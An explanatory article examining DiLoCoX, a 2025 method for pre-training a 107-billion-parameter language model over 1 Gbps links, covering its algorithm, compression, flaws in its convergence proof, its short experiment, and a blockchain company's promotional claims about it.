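# DiLoCoX: the 2025 claim to train a 107-billion-parameter model over slow links

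## How DiLoCoX trains a model over slow links

DiLoCoX is a method for training large language models across groups of chips connected only by slow network links. Developers normally train the largest models inside a single data center, where thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) exchange data over dedicated cabling at hundreds of gigabits per second. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *DiLoCoX* that they pre-trained a model with 107 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, or weights) over links of 1 gigabit per second (Gbps), roughly the speed of an office internet connection. They report that training was 357 times as fast as standard training over the same links, with a negligible loss of quality. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, no decentralized method had previously worked on models above 100 billion parameters.

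Six of the nine authors work for China Mobile's software company in Suzhou. The other three, Ming Wu, Jason Zeng and Michael Heinrich, belong to Zero Gravity Labs, a blockchain company better known as 0G. 0G lists Heinrich as co-founder and chief executive and Wu as chief technology officer. *DiLoCoX*, a 2026 article on 0G's website, presents the method as the training layer of a commercial product line that includes a marketplace for GPU time, so 0G has a financial interest in the method.

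In this field, "decentralized" usually refers to training on hardware owned by many independent parties and connected by ordinary internet links, while training across several sites with one owner is called "distributed". Qi and colleagues call any set of clusters with slow links between them decentralized, whoever owns the clusters.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A language model learns in small steps. At each step, the software processes a batch of text and computes a gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each parameter would raise or lower the prediction error. An optimizer then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. To use many chips at once, engineers make several complete copies of the model, called replicas, and feed each one different text. The replicas must average their gradients before they update, or they would become different models. An operation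 called AllReduce does this averaging, and in standard training it runs at every step.

The gradient has one entry per parameter, so training a large model means exchanging a huge amount of data every second or so. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) simulated how fast the links between sites must be to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. A 100-billion-parameter model with standard training needed about 300 Gbps.

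### DiLoCo

The Google DeepMind paper *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposed that replicas average far less often. One round of its method goes as follows.

1. All replicas start from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone for H inner steps on its own share of the data. The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models, which adapts the size of the step for each parameter.
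3. Each replica *i* subtracts its new weights from the old ones: δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This difference is the pseudo-gradient.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients with AllReduce, which gives Δ.
5. An outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient and updates θ. The next round starts from the result.

With a plain outer step of size one, the new θ would be the average of the replicas' weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier outer steps into the current one, because it worked best of the outer optimizers that Douillard and colleagues tried. Each replica also keeps its AdamW optimizer state from one round to the next. According to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), this is the important difference between DiLoCo and FedOpt, an older algorithm for training across many separate devices.

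One round sends as much data as one step of standard training, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. The main DiLoCo experiment trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight replicas and H = 500. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). A model trained with the same amount of computation, but with gradients exchanged at every step, reached 15.30.

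Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, reimplemented the method as open-source software and used it to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They ran four replicas in Canada, Finland and two US states, over links of 127 to 935 megabits per second. The replicas trained independently for about 67 minutes, then stopped for about 300 seconds to average their updates. These pauses took up 6.9% of the training time. Long rounds raised perplexity more for this model than for smaller ones. Its perplexity was 11.14 with 500 steps between exchanges (H = 500) and 10.76 with H = 125, compared with 10.52 when the replicas exchanged updates at every step.

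With a model a hundred times larger, the pause grows and the model no longer fits on a chip. According to the Streaming DiLoCo paper by Douillard and colleagues, a DiLoCo replica stores five numbers for each parameter: the weight, two running averages for AdamW, the shared weight from the last round, and the outer momentum. At four bytes per number, 100 billion parameters need 2,000 gigabytes (GB). The Nvidia A800 chips that Qi and colleagues used hold 40 GB each.

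### Splitting the model across chips

Qi and colleagues write that DiLoCo and OpenDiLoCo rely on data parallelism alone, meaning complete copies of the model, and do not support FSDP, a common technique for spreading one copy over several chips. This is roughly true of the software that people had run, but the method itself does not require each copy to fit on one chip. The original DiLoCo paper says that workers could use standard model parallelism for their inner steps. Jaghouar and colleagues built FSDP into OpenDiLoCo, but switched off its splitting function because it clashed with their averaging software. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, each replica used FSDP.

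DiLoCoX uses pipeline parallelism, which splits the model by layers into M stages and puts each stage on its own chip. For each batch of text, each chip sends its intermediate results to the next, and the gradients travel back through the stages in reverse order. With D copies of the pipeline, the system has N = M × D workers.

Each worker holds an inner and an outer optimizer for only its own slice of the model. After H steps, it computes the pseudo-gradient for that slice and averages it with those from the other workers that hold the same slice. OpenDiLoCo had put the whole outer optimizer on the first worker of each machine, which filled that chip's memory sooner than the others'. In the paper's illustration, 32 chips form two clusters of 16, and each cluster contains two pipelines of eight stages.

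The paper does not give the layout of the 107-billion-parameter run. That layout cannot be the one in the illustration unless the team stored much of the data in lower precision or off the chip, because with eight stages each chip would have to hold about 250 GB.

Pipelines add their own load to a slow network, because the stages exchange data at every step, whatever H is. *DiLoCo-SWARM* (Senghaas, 2025), a student research project at EPFL in Lausanne, had already combined DiLoCo with pipeline parallelism five months before DiLoCoX. Senghaas trained a model of about 180 million parameters on eight chips in one machine, with two stages and an averaging round every 50 steps. Quality held up, with a perplexity of 30.15 against 30.22 when averaging at every step. Total traffic fell only moderately, though, because the traffic between stages remained. This matters less for larger models, because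 pseudo-gradients grow with the full parameter count, while pipeline traffic grows only with the width of the layers.

In the DiLoCoX illustration, each pipeline sits inside one cluster, which keeps its traffic off the slow links, and Qi and colleagues count only the traffic between clusters. Every cluster must then have enough well-connected chips to hold at least one whole copy of the model, so a volunteer with a single gaming GPU could not take part. For 100 billion parameters at full precision, a copy needs fifty 40 GB chips before any working memory.

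### Training while the averages travel

In DiLoCo all chips stand idle while the pseudo-gradients cross the network. DiLoCoX lets them carry on. When the first H steps end, each replica sends off its pseudo-gradient and immediately begins the next H steps. By the time it finishes those, the average from the first round has arrived. The replica then sends its second pseudo-gradient and uses the *first* average for the outer step:

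θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = OuterOpt(θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, Δ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

Ordinary DiLoCo would use Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ here. As long as the transfer takes less time than H training steps, the network doesn't slow training. But what the replicas learn in one round reaches the shared weights one round late. Qi and colleagues justify this by assuming that pseudo-gradients "will not change significantly between two consecutive outer steps".

Four months earlier, Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025) had tested the same form of update in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, calling it "naïve delayed outer gradients". They trained a 500-million-parameter model with two replicas and H = 30, and measured its loss, the average prediction error on text.

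| Outer update | Loss |
|---|---|
| No overlap beyond a round's end | 2.67 |
| One round late | 3.01 |
| One round late, lower learning rate | 2.73 |
| One round late, "eager" correction | 2.69 |

An increase from 2.67 to 3.01 is large for a change that affects only the timing. Lowering the learning rate removed most of that increase, so the delay is workable with careful tuning. The delay also does more harm when rounds are longer. Between H = 5 and H = 500, the delayed version's loss rose by 6%, even with the outer learning rate cut to a quarter.

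In the eager correction, each replica makes use of its own latest pseudo-gradient, which it has before the others' arrive. It takes the late average and replaces its own old contribution with the new one. Kale and colleagues found that this recovers nearly all of the lost quality. DiLoCoX does not use this correction, or the safeguards in *CO2* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method that also ran one outer step behind. Sun and colleagues found that the delay could occasionally destabilize training, so they shrank the outer update when the weights had moved far since the last round and capped extreme values in the momentum.

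In *LACCO*, Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026) list the plain delay among methods whose stale updates can degrade convergence. They propose an algorithm that alternates between two sets of weights so that no update arrives late. In their tests, on models of up to 500 million parameters, it beat both the delayed and the eager version. They did not include DiLoCoX in their comparison of overlap methods.

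### Compression, and a worked example

The delay hides a transfer only if the transfer is shorter than the round. Qi and colleagues show with an example how far from true this is for a large model. Take 100 billion parameters in 32-bit form, which makes 400 GB, and three clusters. In the ring version of AllReduce, where each cluster passes pieces of the data to its neighbor, a link carries 2(C − 1)/C times the size of the model for C clusters:

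2 × (3 − 1)/3 × 400 GB ≈ 533 GB

At 1 Gbps, or an eighth of a gigabyte per second, this takes about 4,267 seconds, or 1.18 hours. If H is 500 and each step lasts one second, the training in between takes 500 seconds. Qi and colleagues put the remaining idle time at about 1.04 hours per round, assuming the overlap. Without it, the chips would wait the full 1.18 hours.

The data must therefore shrink by a factor of at least 8.5, and Qi and colleagues aim for more than 10. They followed the example of CocktailSGD, a 2023 method for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) over 500-megabit links. As they describe it, CocktailSGD selects gradient entries at random, keeps the largest of those and rounds them to a few bits, which shrinks the data by a factor of up to 117 on models of up to 20 billion parameters. It has no local steps, so the whole reduction has to come from compression,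 and Qi and colleagues suspect that compressing so aggressively harms convergence. They also object to picking the largest entries, because each replica picks different ones. The replicas then have to send lists of positions along with the values, and a central server, instead of AllReduce, has to merge them.

DiLoCoX combines two compression techniques that the paper describes as compatible with AllReduce. Low-rank approximation replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. A square matrix with 8,192 rows has 67 million entries, while two factors of rank 2,048 have 34 million in total. This halves the data, matching the paper's "approximately 2x" for this rank. Quantization then rounds each number from 32 bits to 4, which reduces the data by a further factor of eight.

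Together they shrink the data 16-fold, from 533 GB to about 33 GB. The transfer then takes about 267 seconds and finishes during the 500 seconds of training. But the margin depends on H. Qi and colleagues start their runs at H = 125, and at one second per step, a 267-second transfer would leave the chips idle for more than half of each round. For the transfer to finish during training at that setting, each step would have to last at least 2.1 seconds.

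With the paper's settings, DiLoCoX compresses gradients eightfold from 16-bit numbers, or sixteenfold from 32-bit ones. Low-rank approximation contributes a factor of two, and going from 16 bits to 4 contributes a factor of four. 0G wrote in a 2026 article that these two methods compress gradients 1,000-fold, but the settings reach that figure only when the eightfold compression is multiplied by the 125 local steps.

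Every compressed exchange loses some information. Each worker stores the error in a buffer and adds it to its next pseudo-gradient, so that the lost information can be sent later. In the paper's pseudocode, the buffer holds the difference between the worker's own pseudo-gradient and the average over all replicas, which combines the compression error with ordinary differences between replicas. The differences between replicas cancel at the next averaging, so the lost information is still recovered, but they probably make each worker's next pseudo-gradient harder to compress.

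Other studies give good support to the 4-bit half of the scheme. Douillard and colleagues saw no harm from 4-bit exchanges in Streaming DiLoCo, even at the billion-parameter scale, though they added up the received values in 32-bit form. Kale and colleagues measured a change in loss of at most 0.12%, including with delayed updates.

### The adaptive rule

The last part of DiLoCoX adjusts the compression as training goes on. Qi and colleagues expect the pseudo-gradients to become simpler over time, so that a lower rank suffices. In support, they cite a 2022 theorem by Feng and colleagues, which shows that rank falls from layer to layer as data moves deeper into a network. They infer from this that rank also falls over the course of training, which the theorem does not show.

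The rule works with a window of *c* outer steps, five in the experiments. During the first few rounds the rank stays at its initial value r₁ and the number of local steps at H₁. After that the software estimates the rank of each averaged pseudo-gradient (the paper gives no formula for this) and sets the new rank rₜ to the mean of the last *c* estimates. The number of local steps follows from it:

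Hₜ = H₁ × (r₁ − rₜ)/r₁

This formula cannot be right as written. If the rank has not fallen, rₜ equals r₁ and the replicas take zero local steps. If it has fallen by a tenth, H drops from 125 to about 12, so the replicas would have to exchange data ten times as often while the data is still nearly as large as at the start. The formula is most likely a misprint for Hₜ = H₁ × rₜ/r₁. That version starts at H₁ without a jump and shortens the rounds in proportion to the transfers, which fits the stated aim of overlapping the two as fully as possible. The pseudocode contains similar slips elsewhere, where it indexes the rank and H by replica although only the index of the outer step makes sense.

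Qi and colleagues submitted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 26 June 2025 and do not appear to have released a corrected version. Anyone reproducing the method has to guess at this rule.

### What was new

Much of DiLoCoX had precedents. In January 2025, five months before DiLoCoX, Google's Streaming DiLoCo had already let replicas train during the exchange and cut the exchanged numbers to 4 bits. It also split the model into fragments and synchronized them in turn, which lowers the peak load on the network and which DiLoCoX does not attempt. Its overlap covered only a few inner steps, but Kale and colleagues extended it to a whole round in February, and Sun and colleagues had done the same for a related algorithm a year before that. DiLoCoX cites none of these three papers. The groups may well have worked in parallel, but someone who reads only the DiLoCoX paper will think the overlap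 originated there.

Those papers don't add a low-rank step to local training and 4-bit numbers, and they have no equivalent of the adaptive rule, whatever its correct form. The bigger difference is model size. The Streaming DiLoCo experiments stopped at 4 billion parameters and those on eager updates at 1 billion. For 100 billion, both teams only simulated how busy the chips would be. Qi and colleagues trained a model of that size on real chips for 4,000 steps.

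## What the paper's proof and experiment show

Qi and colleagues support DiLoCoX with a convergence proof and with training runs at two model sizes. The proof leaves out the one-round delay, and its treatment of compression contains errors that a reader can find by hand, although they write that the proof justifies both. The training runs are better evidence, because they show the software training a 107-billion-parameter model under a 1 Gbps limit. But the runs were very short, and the 357-fold speedup is measured against a method that hardly anyone would choose for such a link.

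### The convergence bound

Training has converged when no small change to the weights lowers the loss any further. At such a point the gradient is zero, so theorists track the squared length of the gradient and try to prove that it shrinks as training goes on. For T outer steps of DiLoCoX, Qi and colleagues state this bound:

average ‖∇f‖² ≤ O( A/√(DHT) + B·ω^(2/3)/T^(2/3) )

A = L(f(θ⁰) − f*)

B = L^(4/3) · (σ² + ξ² + η²H²σ²)^(1/3)

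D is the number of replicas and H the number of local steps. A grows with the gap between the starting loss f(θ⁰) and the lowest possible loss f*. L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters change. B combines the noise from random batches (σ²), the differences between the replicas' data (ξ²) and the drift during local steps, which depends on the inner learning rate η. ω² is the share of the pseudo-gradient's squared length that compression may destroy, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

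The compression term shrinks faster than the optimization term as T grows, because its denominator contains T^(2/3) rather than √T. Qi and colleagues conclude that compression has almost no effect on convergence when ω² is close to zero.

Their formula for ω² is wrong, however. For rank r and q bits per number they give:

ω² = 1 − (r/d) · 2^(−q)

The error in this formula rises with the number of bits, q, when it should fall. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and the paper's rank of 2,048, r/d is a quarter if d is the number of rows. (The paper defines d as the dimension of all the parameters together, which would make r/d practically zero.) With r/d at a quarter, the formula gives an error of 0.75 for zero bits, 0.98 for 4 bits and almost exactly 1 for 32 bits, which implies that sending nothing would be the most accurate choice.

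The paper's own ingredients lead to a more sensible result. The low-rank step loses at most a share 1 − r/d, and rounding loses a share 2^(−q) of what remains. If the rounding is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the two losses simply add up:

ω² = (1 − r/d) + (r/d) · 2^(−q) = 1 − (r/d)(1 − 2^(−q))

With the same matrix and 4 bits, this gives a worst case of 0.77. Real pseudo-gradients probably lose much less, because a few directions usually account for most of their length, but Qi and colleagues don't report how much theirs lost. ω² approaches zero only when r approaches d and q grows large, which means hardly compressing at all.

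The paper's own algebra also contradicts the claim that compression matters less and less. Just before the final bound, the proof multiplies a noise term by the outer step size γ. Qi and colleagues then choose a γ that contains the piece ω^(2/3)/(L·T^(1/3)). Multiplying the noise term by this piece gives a term that shrinks only as 1/T^(1/3), which the final bound omits. After 1,000 outer steps, 1/T^(1/3) is 0.1, while 1/√T is about 0.03. With the missing term restored, compression would dominate the bound in the long run.

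### The missing delay

At outer step t, DiLoCoX updates the weights θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ with pseudo-gradients that the replicas measured from θ⁽ᵗ⁻²⁾. A proof that covers this delay has to limit how much the gradient can change between those two points. Qi and colleagues split the error of each update into compression error, drift during the local steps and sampling noise, none of which accounts for the delay. The distance between θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ and θ⁽ᵗ⁻²⁾ appears once, in a term that comes from the outer momentum, but they drop that term without explanation before the final bound. 0G was therefore mistaken when it wrote in a 2026 article that the paper proves the delay harmless.

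The drift part of the proof is also flawed. It bounds the squared difference between a replica's pseudo-gradient and the true gradient by L²η²H²σ². If the inner learning rate η is almost zero, the replicas barely move, so both their pseudo-gradients and the bound are almost zero. The inequality could then hold only if the true gradient were almost zero too, whatever the model's current parameters.

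None of this means that the method fails to converge. Stich and Karimireddy (2019), in *The Error-Feedback Framework*, analyzed a simpler algorithm, plain gradient descent with updates that arrive τ steps late. To bring the squared gradient down to ε, it needs a number of steps of the order of

Lτ(f(θ⁰) − f*)/ε + Lσ²(f(θ⁰) − f*)/ε²

The delay τ multiplies only the left-hand term. As ε gets smaller, the right-hand term dominates and the delay stops mattering. A correct proof for DiLoCoX might well look similar, but it would also have to handle AdamW, momentum and the local steps. Sun and colleagues called a convergence guarantee "imperative" for the late updates in their own method, CO2, and supplied one. Kale and colleagues left the theory of delayed outer gradients to future work. As late as November 2026, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues put a question mark under "convergence guarantees" for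 DiLoCo with a plain one-round delay.

### The large training run

For the main experiment, Qi and colleagues took the design of Qwen1.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and cut it from 80 layers to 78 to save memory. They trained it on 160 A800 chips across 20 machines. They emulated the slow network by using Linux's traffic control tool to limit data-parallel traffic, the exchange between replicas, to 1 Gbps. They don't mention any limit on traffic between pipeline stages, added latency, dropped connections or failing machines.

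The paper does not give the number of replicas, but the chips' memory allows an estimate. AdamW training takes 16 bytes per parameter, according to *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, and DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds eight more. At 24 bytes each, 107 billion parameters need about 2,570 GB. The 160 chips hold 6,400 GB in total, enough for two replicas of 80 chips each. This estimate assumes full precision and nothing stored off the chips, and it ignores working memory, which would leave less room. The unusual number of layers would suit this layout, since 78 layers plus an input and an output layer make 80 pieces, one per chip.

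On this estimate, the 20 machines formed two groups of ten rather than 20 independent participants, and the chips within each group passed data along the pipeline at full speed. According to Lenovo Press, A800 chips inside a single server can exchange up to 400 gigabytes per second, which is 3,200 times the speed of a 1 Gbps link.

The training text was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly one token for every thousand parameters, while a common rule for pre-training is 20 tokens per parameter. All runs lasted 4,000 steps. With 125 local steps per round, the replicas averaged their work only about 32 times.

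Qi and colleagues state neither the batch size nor the total number of tokens, but their AllReduce speed of 10.4 tokens per second allows a rough guess at both. Averaging 32-bit gradients between two replicas means sending 428 GB, which takes 3,424 seconds at 1 Gbps. AllReduce would process about 36,000 tokens in that time, so the batch must be about that size. If each of the ten machines in a group had its own 1 Gbps link, the transfer would be ten times faster and the batch would be about 3,600 tokens. The full 4,000 steps would therefore cover between 14 and 142 million tokens, which DiLoCoX would take between one and eleven hours to process.

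Training with AllReduce would take between two weeks and five months. The team may well have measured AllReduce's loss without the speed limit, since the limit affects only training time, but the paper doesn't include this detail.

### What happened to the loss

The perplexities and the last column below follow from the reported losses and speeds.

| Method | Loss | Perplexity | Tokens per second | Speed relative to AllReduce |
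|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllReduce | 3.90 | 49 | 10.4 | 1 |
| DiLoCoX, complete | 4.20 | 67 | 3,728 | 357 |
| DiLoCoX without overlap | 4.15 | 63 | 2,197 | 211 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 56 | 1,168 | 112 |
| CocktailSGD | 5.23 | 187 | 2,427 | 233 |

A loss of 4.20 is 7.7% higher than a loss of 3.90, and because loss is a logarithm, the perplexity is 35% higher. Qi and colleagues call this difference negligible. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, DiLoCo models with 2.4 billion parameters ended with losses between 0.4% lower and 1.1% higher than standard training, depending on the number of replicas. Those runs averaged every 30 steps, used well-tuned settings and had the full 20 tokens per parameter.

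The shortness of the DiLoCoX run may account for part of the difference. Kale and colleagues found that the extra loss from their own overlap method shrank from 0.02 to 0.01 when they trained a billion-parameter model on ten times as much text. DiLoCoX might also catch up with longer training, but 32 rounds are too few to tell. Even the AllReduce model had barely begun to learn. Its loss of 3.90 is worse than the 3.49 that a conventionally trained model with 35 million parameters reached in the scaling study, though the comparison is rough because the two used different text. The DiLoCoX figures are training losses, and the paper reports no results on held-out text or benchmarks.

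Adding compression raised the loss by 0.18, from 4.02 to 4.20, while adding the overlap raised it by 0.05. The 4-bit rounding probably didn't cause the larger increase, because it did little harm in Google's experiments. The low-rank step or the adaptive rule is more likely, but Qi and colleagues only switched the whole compression scheme on or off, so their results cannot separate the two. They report one loss per setting and no repeat runs, which makes a difference as small as 0.05 hard to trust. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues found that the same kind of delay raised the loss by 0.12 in a 500-million-parameter model.

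### The smaller test and the rival methods

Qi and colleagues also trained OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter design from Meta, on two machines with 16 chips in total. DiLoCoX used 125 local steps and 4-bit numbers, without the adaptive scheme. After 4,000 steps, the losses were 4.06 for AllReduce, 4.27 for DiLoCoX, 5.37 for OpenDiLoCo and 5.79 for CocktailSGD. DiLoCoX processed 23,880 tokens per second, 32 times AllReduce's 745, while CocktailSGD processed 16,161.

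DiLoCoX beat the other low-traffic methods by a wide margin, but in a test that put them at a disadvantage. Qi and colleagues set all three methods to reduce traffic by the same factor, 500 for the small model and 1,000 for the large one. For OpenDiLoCo this meant 500 local steps per round, and so only eight rounds in the run. Its final loss was 1.31 higher than AllReduce's, although Qi and colleagues write in their introduction that OpenDiLoCo can train a 1.1-billion-parameter model with negligible degradation. Too few rounds, poor tuning or both could explain the gap, and Jaghouar and colleagues had themselves warned that OpenDiLoCo with eight workers lags behind standard training in shorter runs.

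The experiment pushed CocktailSGD even further outside its tested range. *CocktailSGD* (2023) covers only fine-tuning, with compression of up to 117 times. A poor loss is not surprising at 1,000 times on a model trained from scratch. The test does support the narrower conclusion that combining local steps with moderate compression works better than getting the whole reduction in communication from one source. Qi and colleagues explain their result the same way.

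The paper also understates DiLoCoX's speed advantage over CocktailSGD on the large model. It reports a ratio of 1.35, but 3,728 divided by 2,427 is 1.54.

### What "357 times" compares

Both speeds in this ratio come from the same chips under the same 1 Gbps limit, yet the paper's conclusion presents it as a 357-fold speedup "compared with a centralized cluster". Qi and colleagues treat AllReduce as equivalent to centralized training. That is fair when comparing loss, since the calculation is the same, but not when comparing speed, because a centralized cluster has fast links.

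A simulation by Kale and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Standard training of a billion-parameter model took 109 hours at 1 Gbps and 0.67 hours with unlimited bandwidth. Their overlapped version of DiLoCo took 0.67 hours at 1 Gbps, which is 163 times faster than standard training on the same link but only as fast as standard training with unlimited bandwidth. *CocktailSGD* does compare its method with training on data center networks, and reports a slowdown of about 1.2 times at 500 Mbps.

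Most of the 357-fold speedup comes from averaging less often. AllReduce spends nearly all its time on transfers, so exchanging once every 125 steps can make training up to 125 times as fast, provided the chips keep computing during the exchange. Without compression, DiLoCoX was 112 times as fast as AllReduce. The paper does not explicitly state that this test overlapped computation with transfers, but the run reached 1,168 tokens per second, and the other speeds in the table imply a maximum of about 1,050 without overlap. Compression increased the speed by a further factor of 3.2 but caused most of the added loss.

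Qi and colleagues did not test how fast the model would train in a data center, but one can compare DiLoCoX's speed with the chips' peak speed. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 642 billion operations per token for this model. At 3,728 tokens per second, DiLoCoX performed about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Lenovo Press gives the A800 a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, which NVIDIA lists as the 16-bit figure for the closely related A100. The peak for 160 chips is therefore 5.0 × 10¹⁶, and DiLoCoX used about 5% of it. At 50%, the level that Kopyshevskiy and colleagues assume in their timing estimates, the same chips would process about 39,000 tokens per second, roughly ten times as many.

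The slow link explains little of this shortfall. Without overlap, the time per token is computing time plus transfer time, or 0.455 milliseconds. With perfect overlap, it is the longer of the two, 0.268 milliseconds, so the shorter is 0.187 milliseconds. Computing takes at least that long, so the chips could not exceed about 5,350 tokens per second, or 7% of their peak, on any network. DiLoCoX therefore probably lost at most 30% of its speed to the link, which is a good result for 1 Gbps. The rest of the inefficiency has other causes, perhaps batches too small to keep a long pipeline busy.

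At the reported speed, these 160 chips would take 18 years to complete a full training run of 2.14 trillion tokens, or twenty tokens per parameter. To finish in three months at the same efficiency per chip, a developer would need about 11,600 chips, or 145 replicas of 80 chips each. Such a run would be a much harder test of the method than the experiment's two replicas. In small models with a plain one-round delay, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues saw the loss rise from 3.03 with two replicas to 3.35 with sixteen.

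## Outside scrutiny and later runs on real networks

0G has advertised the 107-billion-parameter run as much more than it was, although it conceded the main limits in March 2026. Outside reviewers saw the result as a promising test of the method but did not count it as a fully trained model. Other developers have trained large models over real long-distance links, but with different methods.

### 0G's claims and concessions

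0G Labs (2025) publicized the paper in a July press release, comparing the model with INTELLECT-1, a model about a tenth of the size that the start-up Prime Intellect had trained over the internet. In *Beyond Centralized Limits*, the company called its model "the First Globally Distributed 100B+ Parameter AI Model". It also promised "full transparency into data, weights, and convergence history" and wrote that contributors with basic bandwidth and computing power could join.

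The experiment does not support this description. Qi and colleagues used 20 machines and slowed the traffic between them with software. They do not report using sites in different countries or outside contributors. 0G had not released the weights. A contributor would also have needed enough well-connected chips to hold a whole copy of the model.

0G Labs issued a new press release about DiLoCoX-107B in March 2026, when a rival was getting attention. Contributors to Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for work on AI, had trained a 72-billion-parameter model called Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026) called DiLoCoX-107B "the world's largest decentralized AI model" and wrote that it ran on ordinary internet connections. A news report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026), repeated further claims that the model was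 48% larger than Bittensor's, that the method cut costs by about 95%, and that the research was peer-reviewed.

Only the first of these claims holds up. The paper appeared on arXiv, a preprint server that does not review papers the way a journal does. The news report also dates the training to July 2025, but the team had already submitted the paper, with its results, on 26 June.

0G Labs credits the 95% figure to Forbes. According to *0G Retrains 107B Model in Public*, the company attributes the saving to removing centralized overhead, not to cheaper hardware. The published experiment measured speed and loss but not cost, and its speed makes such a saving hard to believe. The chips ran at roughly a tenth of the efficiency of a well-run data center, so to train a model for 95% less, 0G would have to pay about 1/200 as much per hour of chip time.

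In the same month, 0G conceded that the 4,000 steps were "a proof-of-concept run, not production-scale training", that the 1 Gbps limit was simulated and "not tested on actual commodity internet", and that the weights were not yet available. These remarks are accurate, but they appear well into an article that opens by saying 0G trained the model "on standard 1 Gbps network connections". The chief executive, Michael Heinrich, had already called DiLoCoX "a proof of concept" in the 2025 press release, but he also credited it with making training possible in "truly decentralized settings".

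0G acknowledged in its March article that Covenant-72B was a milestone and that anyone could download it. But it argued that the two projects were different: "Covenant is a model. DiLoCoX is a framework." The distinction is weak. Covenant-72B was built with an optimizer called SparseLoCo and a system called Gauntlet that checks contributions, and neither appears to be limited to one model. Showing that a framework for training large models works also requires a well-trained large model, which 0G doesn't have yet.

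In the same article, 0G compared DiLoCoX's "357x" with Covenant's "146x" under the heading of communication efficiency. However, 357x is a ratio of training speeds, while 146x is how much Covenant compressed each exchange of data. DiLoCoX compressed each exchange by a factor of 8 or 16. With the local steps between exchanges included, DiLoCoX reduced communication by a factor of 1,000 to 2,000. Covenant's peers exchanged data every 30 steps, for a total reduction of about 4,400 times.

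### How outsiders counted the run

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reviewed the paper within days of its release in issue 418 of *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research. He thought the result significant because distributed training had until then reached only about 10 to 30 billion parameters. But the paper did not disclose the number of training tokens or include detailed evaluations, so Clark judged that the models were probably "significantly undertrained". He thought the researchers had "substantially de-risked" training at more than 100 billion parameters, though they had not strictly trained a full model of that size.

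That is a fair judgment of the software, since the team showed that the model fits, the exchanges work at this size and the loss falls. It is more generous about the training, because the run was too short to show whether the method works over a long run with many participants. Clark also expected centralized training to stay ahead of decentralized training, because it will always have less communication overhead.

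Two later surveys leave out DiLoCoX without explaining why, although its model has more parameters than those they rank as the largest. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) lists INTELLECT-1, Protocol Model 8B and Consilience 40B as the largest decentralized pre-training runs up to December 2025. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls Covenant-72B the largest published run based on DiLoCo, with 72.7 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations).

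The DiLoCoX run would rank far below these runs by training compute, which depends on both model size and the amount of training text. It used an estimated 14 to 142 million tokens, or between 9 × 10¹⁸ and 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. INTELLECT-1 used at least 650 times as much compute, and Covenant-72B at least 5,000 times. The claim to the largest decentralized model is therefore based only on parameter count, which a developer can increase without training the model well.

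### The promised retraining

0G announced in March 2026 that it was retraining the 107-billion-parameter model in public. *0G Retrains 107B Model in Public* describes a plan to document each stage, with checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model), convergence data and data sources. 0G also promised to open participation to the community and release the final weights. 0G Labs wrote in its press release that the public would be able to audit all checkpoints.

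By early December 2026, 0G does not appear to have published any weights, checkpoints or progress report from this run. Eight months is not long to train a model this large, which at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much as Covenant-72B. The apparent lack of progress reports is harder to explain than the lack of a finished model, because 0G had promised to report along the way.

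0G has released two smaller models since. One is 0GM-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter model released in May 2026. In *0G's first proprietary AI model is live*, 0G Labs called it the first model the company had trained, deployed and served through its own systems, and wrote that both pre-training and later training took place on its GPU marketplace. However, 0GM-1.0 is a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3.6, which Alibaba had already pre-trained.

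The second model, 0GM-2.0, came out on 3 December 2026 and also has 35 billion parameters. Riley (2026) reports in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* that its main novelty is a built-in memory of up to 120 million tokens. The company plans to bring this memory design to larger models next. Riley does not mention the 107-billion-parameter retraining.

Neither announcement mentions DiLoCoX, so it is unclear whether 0G used it for either model. 0G probably did not use it for 0GM-1.0, since it promotes the method elsewhere and would have had good reason to mention it. 0G also did not need DiLoCoX to train a 35-billion-parameter model, because at 16 bytes per parameter the weights and optimizer data take up 560 GB, which fits in the 640 GB of memory on a single server with eight 80 GB chips.

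### Five runs compared

Four other projects used real long-distance links. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on contributors' machines, and Covenant AI opened Covenant-72B to anyone with suitable hardware. Macrocosmos, another company that builds on Bittensor, trained Orion-100B on chips it rented in five US data centers. Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with Decoupled DiLoCo, a new version of its method. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are decentralized in the usual sense, while the other two are distributed, because one company controlled all the machines in each case.

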